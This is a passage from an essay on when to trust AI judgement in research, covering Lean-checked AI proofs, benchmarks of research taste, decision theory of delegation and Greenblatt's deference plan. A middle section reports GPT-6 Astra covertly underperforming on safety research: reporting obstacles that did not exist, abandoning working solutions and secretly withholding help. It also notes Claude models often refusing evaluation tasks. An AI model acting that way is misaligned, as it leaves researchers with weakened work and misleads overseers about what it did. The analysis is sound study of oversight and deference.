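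AI review gives a different kind of assurance from Lean. OSVerify uses no formal proof checker, according to *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). If an AI reviewer points to a mistake, an expert can read the passage and see whether the reviewer is right. A report of no mistakes gives the expert no passage to check, so anyone who relies on it is trusting the reviewer.

Lean also cannot determine who deserves credit, because a proof compiles regardless of who had the ideas. Douglas, Gross and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. Mint reports that Tadeusz Balaban developed the methods in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI seeks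 no academic credit for its models' discoveries and leaves outside groups to credit earlier researchers. Those groups have to read the older papers and judge how much of the proof is new.

### Trusting the checker instead of the AI

Someone who accepts the Yang–Mills proof because it compiles is relying on the proof assistant's kernel rather than deferring to the AI, since the same million lines would be just as convincing from an unreliable source. The AI could mislead her only through the definitions, the axioms or the statement of the theorem, all of which she can inspect.

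Most people can't inspect them, so they defer to the physicists who did. Other experts also had to defer for two weeks, because the committee didn't release the Lean code until November. A proof that can be checked in principle doesn't protect outsiders while it is private. The committee has since released the rest of OpenAI's material.

Experts who could check a proof sometimes accept it before doing so. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses an AI proof of a theorem that had been one of his favourite open problems since 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because he had heard that there was a Lean version. That was reasonable, but he was relying on a report that someone had checked it.

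### Choosing what to study

The physicist Vishnu Jejjala, quoted in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, says the Yang–Mills result shows what language models can do when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down. He argues that choosing the right physical principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem.

Much AI safety research is closer to the second task Jejjala describes, choosing principles. A lab may have to choose between studying why models deceive people and studying how they handle ambiguous instructions. The lab may not find out for years whether the chosen project was useful, and it will never learn what the other one would have produced.

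*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge such choices. The models were shown pairs of proposals for empirical safety research and had to pick the one that experienced safety researchers preferred. The researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

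With only 92 pairs, small differences between models mean little. Fable 5's score equals about 55 pairs, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in 25. The gap between 60% and 77% is much less likely to be due to luck. The 77% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary proposals, because the test left out pairs on which researchers were unsure. A reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

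### When agreement with experts is the wrong standard

A model could also disagree with the experts because it is right and they are wrong. Suppose the experts pick the better proposal with probability h and the model does so with probability m, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree with probability

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

| Experts right | Model right | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
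| 80% | 67% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 80%, by copying the experts | 100% |

A perfect judge could therefore get the same score as a mediocre one, and a model that copied the experts' mistakes would score higher than both. This could happen even if the experts largely agreed, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

Agreement with experts is still a sensible minimum standard. Experienced researchers surely know something about which projects are promising, and there is no reason yet to prefer the judgement of a model that often can't tell which proposals they feel strongly about. But the standard becomes less useful as models improve, because a model with better judgement than a lab's experts would be useful mainly where it disagrees with them.

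*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges AI research proposals against what researchers went on to do. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the test compared these with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely matched the specific approaches that researchers pursued.

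A field can pursue the wrong ideas, so a mismatch between a model's ideas and the field's could mean that the model had found an opportunity everyone else missed. But blinded expert reviewers gave the worst ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it again relies on expert opinion, much as people can test a moral adviser only against moral judgements they already hold.

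Results would be a better standard where they arrive soon enough. A lab could fund some projects that its experts prefer and some that the AI prefers, then compare how much each group reduced a measurable fault in a model. Researchers can also simulate the problem of judging something smarter than oneself by having a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that study this method, called weak-to-strong supervision. Researchers can measure whether the stronger model ends up better than its supervisor only if they know the right answers.

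### An adviser that holds back

Even an AI with excellent judgement is a poor adviser if it doesn't try to help. In August 2026, OpenAI staff using GPT-6 Astra for safety research noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study OpenAI published in November, describes one researcher whose project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

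OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The two versions of each task used technically identical code, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two.

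OpenAI then recalculated the gap after excluding certain runs.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding runs where Astra's reasoning stated an intention to secretly withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding runs with even brief ethical doubts in the reasoning | 0.75 |

Most of the gap appears in runs where Astra expressed an ethical doubt but never stated a plan to do less. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams's explanation that the model may find these tasks "sketchy" but not want to refuse openly. The gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful, which fits that explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that don't appear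 in the model's written reasoning.

The cause is still uncertain. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI found that one automated grader sometimes scored secretly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or complete work, but couldn't show that this grader caused the gap.

In everyday use inside OpenAI, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to give less help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures probably miss most of the problem, because excluding such cases from the experiment reduced the gap only from 5 points to 4.7.

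In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed none, although two Claude models frequently refused to take part. Open refusal would have done less damage than quietly weakened work, because a researcher who meets a refusal can use another model or do the work herself, while one who receives weakened work may conclude that the idea was bad. If a lab had two equally promising projects and Astra completed 10 items on one and 16 on the other, the second would look 60% more productive, and the lab might move its staff there without having asked Astra for advice.

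Astra's doubts may have been well meant, and some of the research may have deserved a refusal. But under Raz's dependence thesis, an authority's directives should reflect the reasons of the people it directs. An adviser that secretly acts on its own reasons doesn't meet that condition, however good those reasons are.

### Why success at proofs may not carry over

A model's ability to settle famous mathematical problems does not establish that a lab should follow its advice on research strategy. One reason is that a proof checker filters the model's errors out of its published record. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 proofs and gets 100 right, and its developer publishes only those that compile. Every published proof is valid, although the model was wrong nine times out of ten. If the same model gave advice that nobody could check, its errors would reach the user along with its successes.

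The two tasks may also require different abilities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, though Mowshowitz also reports that most feedback on the model has been negative.

Checking also limits what a model can gain by bluffing or holding back, because a proof with a missing step fails however persuasive it looks. On an open-ended question, a model can score well in training by producing whatever its grader likes, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at that. More training on such questions might therefore make its advice more convincing without making it better.

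### Letting AI manage the risks of AI

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a much larger handover. Greenblatt uses "defer" largely to mean delegate, with AI systems doing nearly all the work of developing their successors, protecting people from other dangers and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects this to become harder to avoid as AI improves. A developer with no time to spare may have no better option, but Greenblatt thinks deferring in a rush is hugely risky and that gaining time would be far better.

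Full deference, on this account, means that people trust the AI with everything and could not stop it if it were badly misaligned. Under partial deference, people might hand over some tasks that are hard to check and keep others, or retain some protection against the AI. For example, if early systems could be trusted with research but were poor at strategy, humans could make the strategic choices until later systems improved.

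The systems must not be scheming against people, a problem Greenblatt mostly sets aside to examine the others. They must also do their best on huge, open-ended tasks whose results nobody can check, and remain correctable by some group of humans. Besides being good at ordinary AI research, they need to anticipate safety problems, handle confused conceptual questions and make good decisions when feedback is poor. Greenblatt would have humans make long-run decisions about values, such as how people should govern the Earth, whereas others would hand moral decisions to AI as well.

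Greenblatt recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be schemers. Even systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people.

These first systems wouldn't need to be perfect, because they could improve the alignment and wisdom of the next generation. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting region from which each generation makes the next one safer to rely on. A simple invented model shows how two systems that look almost equally good at the start could lead to opposite results. If one generation gets e per cent of important safety decisions wrong, the next gets e²/10 per cent wrong. Starting at 8%, the error rate falls to 6.4%, then 4.1%, then 1.7%. Starting at 12%, it rises to 14.4%, then 20.7%, then 43%.

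Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works, how hard it would be to reach, or how much extra work each generation would need to do to stay in it. That work might be negligible, or it might be ten times the effort of making the systems more capable.

Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks successfully at over 90%, given a good start and about a month's lead over other dangers. The overall chance of success could be much lower. If the chance of a good start were 60%, and a bad start always ended in failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would give 54% overall.

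The process also depends on the judgements that are hardest to test, because an AI improving its successor has to decide which safety problems matter and when it has done enough. Greenblatt accepts that people can't effectively check this work, and that the systems may not know how much effort to put into it. A system with poor judgement could sincerely report that its successor was safer when it wasn't.

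### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

Greenblatt's plan hands off both trust and decisions to AI systems, though either can happen without the other. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm if the systems chose to. They hand off decisions when they let the systems decide, either officially or by approving whatever the systems propose.

For example, a company that lets an AI write its security software has handed off trust if the AI could hide a flaw that nobody would find, even if the company's engineers still make every decision about what to build. Conversely, a lab might let an AI decide which of 20 approved experiments to run overnight, but the AI can do little damage by choosing among them.

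People need good grounds to think that AI systems won't turn against them before handing off trust. Before handing off important decisions, they also need to know whether the systems have good judgement and suitable priorities. An honest and obedient research director could still lead a lab in the wrong direction by preferring elegant theory to urgent problems.

Keeping a person formally in charge doesn't prevent either handover. A committee that approves every AI proposal has handed the decisions to the AI. As in cancer screening, its review is worthwhile only if the reviewers can tell the AI's errors from its correct answers.

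Both handovers are matters of degree. A firm's employees could ruin it if they all conspired, but its owners seldom think they have handed over their trust, because the law and the employees' separate interests make a conspiracy unlikely. Similarly, how much trust people place in a group of AI systems depends on whether the systems could act together and what would stop them.

### Delegating to an agent with different values

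People often delegate to someone whose values differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees they would rather not pay. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is rational to do this with an AI. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which options and problems are open to it (its "reach").

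If the AI shares a person's values and faces the same problems, she should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Formally, this requires

E[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every payoff X and every threshold t. Here E is her expectation and E_AI is the AI's. Whenever she learns that the AI expects a payoff of at least t, she must come to expect at least t as well.

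Suppose a researcher thinks a method has a 50% chance of working and must bet one unit on whether it does. On her own, she expects to break even. She knows that the AI will be 80% confident the method works if it does, and 90% confident it fails if it doesn't. The AI would always choose the winning side, so delegating the bet is worth one unit to her.

The condition is stricter when values may differ. Let u be her values and v the AI's. For any two acts a and b, delegating every decision requires that

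if E[u(a) | the AI's beliefs and values] > E[u(b) | the AI's beliefs and values], then E_AI[v(a)] > E_AI[v(b)].

In other words, if she would prefer a to b once she knew exactly what the AI believed and wanted, the AI must also prefer a to b. A single exception breaks the condition, because she could face a choice between just those two acts, and then she would do better to decide for herself. Delegating everything therefore requires nearly perfect alignment.

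Delegating a limited range of decisions only has to pay on average. Suppose a lab must choose 100 experiments, and its researchers would choose well 60 times, gaining one unit each time. An AI shares the lab's aims in 85 of the choices and gets 90% of those right, which is worth 76.5 units. In the other 15 it pursues a different aim, at a cost to the lab of c units each. Delegating is better if

76.5 − 15c > 60,

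or when c is below 1.1. If those 15 choices merely produce useless experiments, c is 0 and the lab gains by delegating despite the misalignment. If each one costs the lab 10 units, perhaps by introducing a flaw into its next model, delegating leaves it with a loss of 73.5.

An AI that can run experiments beyond the researchers' abilities may be worth using even if it pursues its own aims more often. But it may also face decisions that the researchers would never have faced, including some where a difference in values would do far more harm.

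Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and maximise expected value, which real AI systems may not do. They argue that opacity and inconsistency would only make delegation harder to justify.

Greenblatt's full deference doesn't strictly require the condition for delegating everything, since a lab has to care only about the decisions its AI will actually face. But nobody can list those decisions in advance or limit the harm a bad one would do. Partial deference lets the lab start with decisions it can list and whose harm it can limit. For example, an AI could choose the next night's experiments while people still decide how to train its successor.
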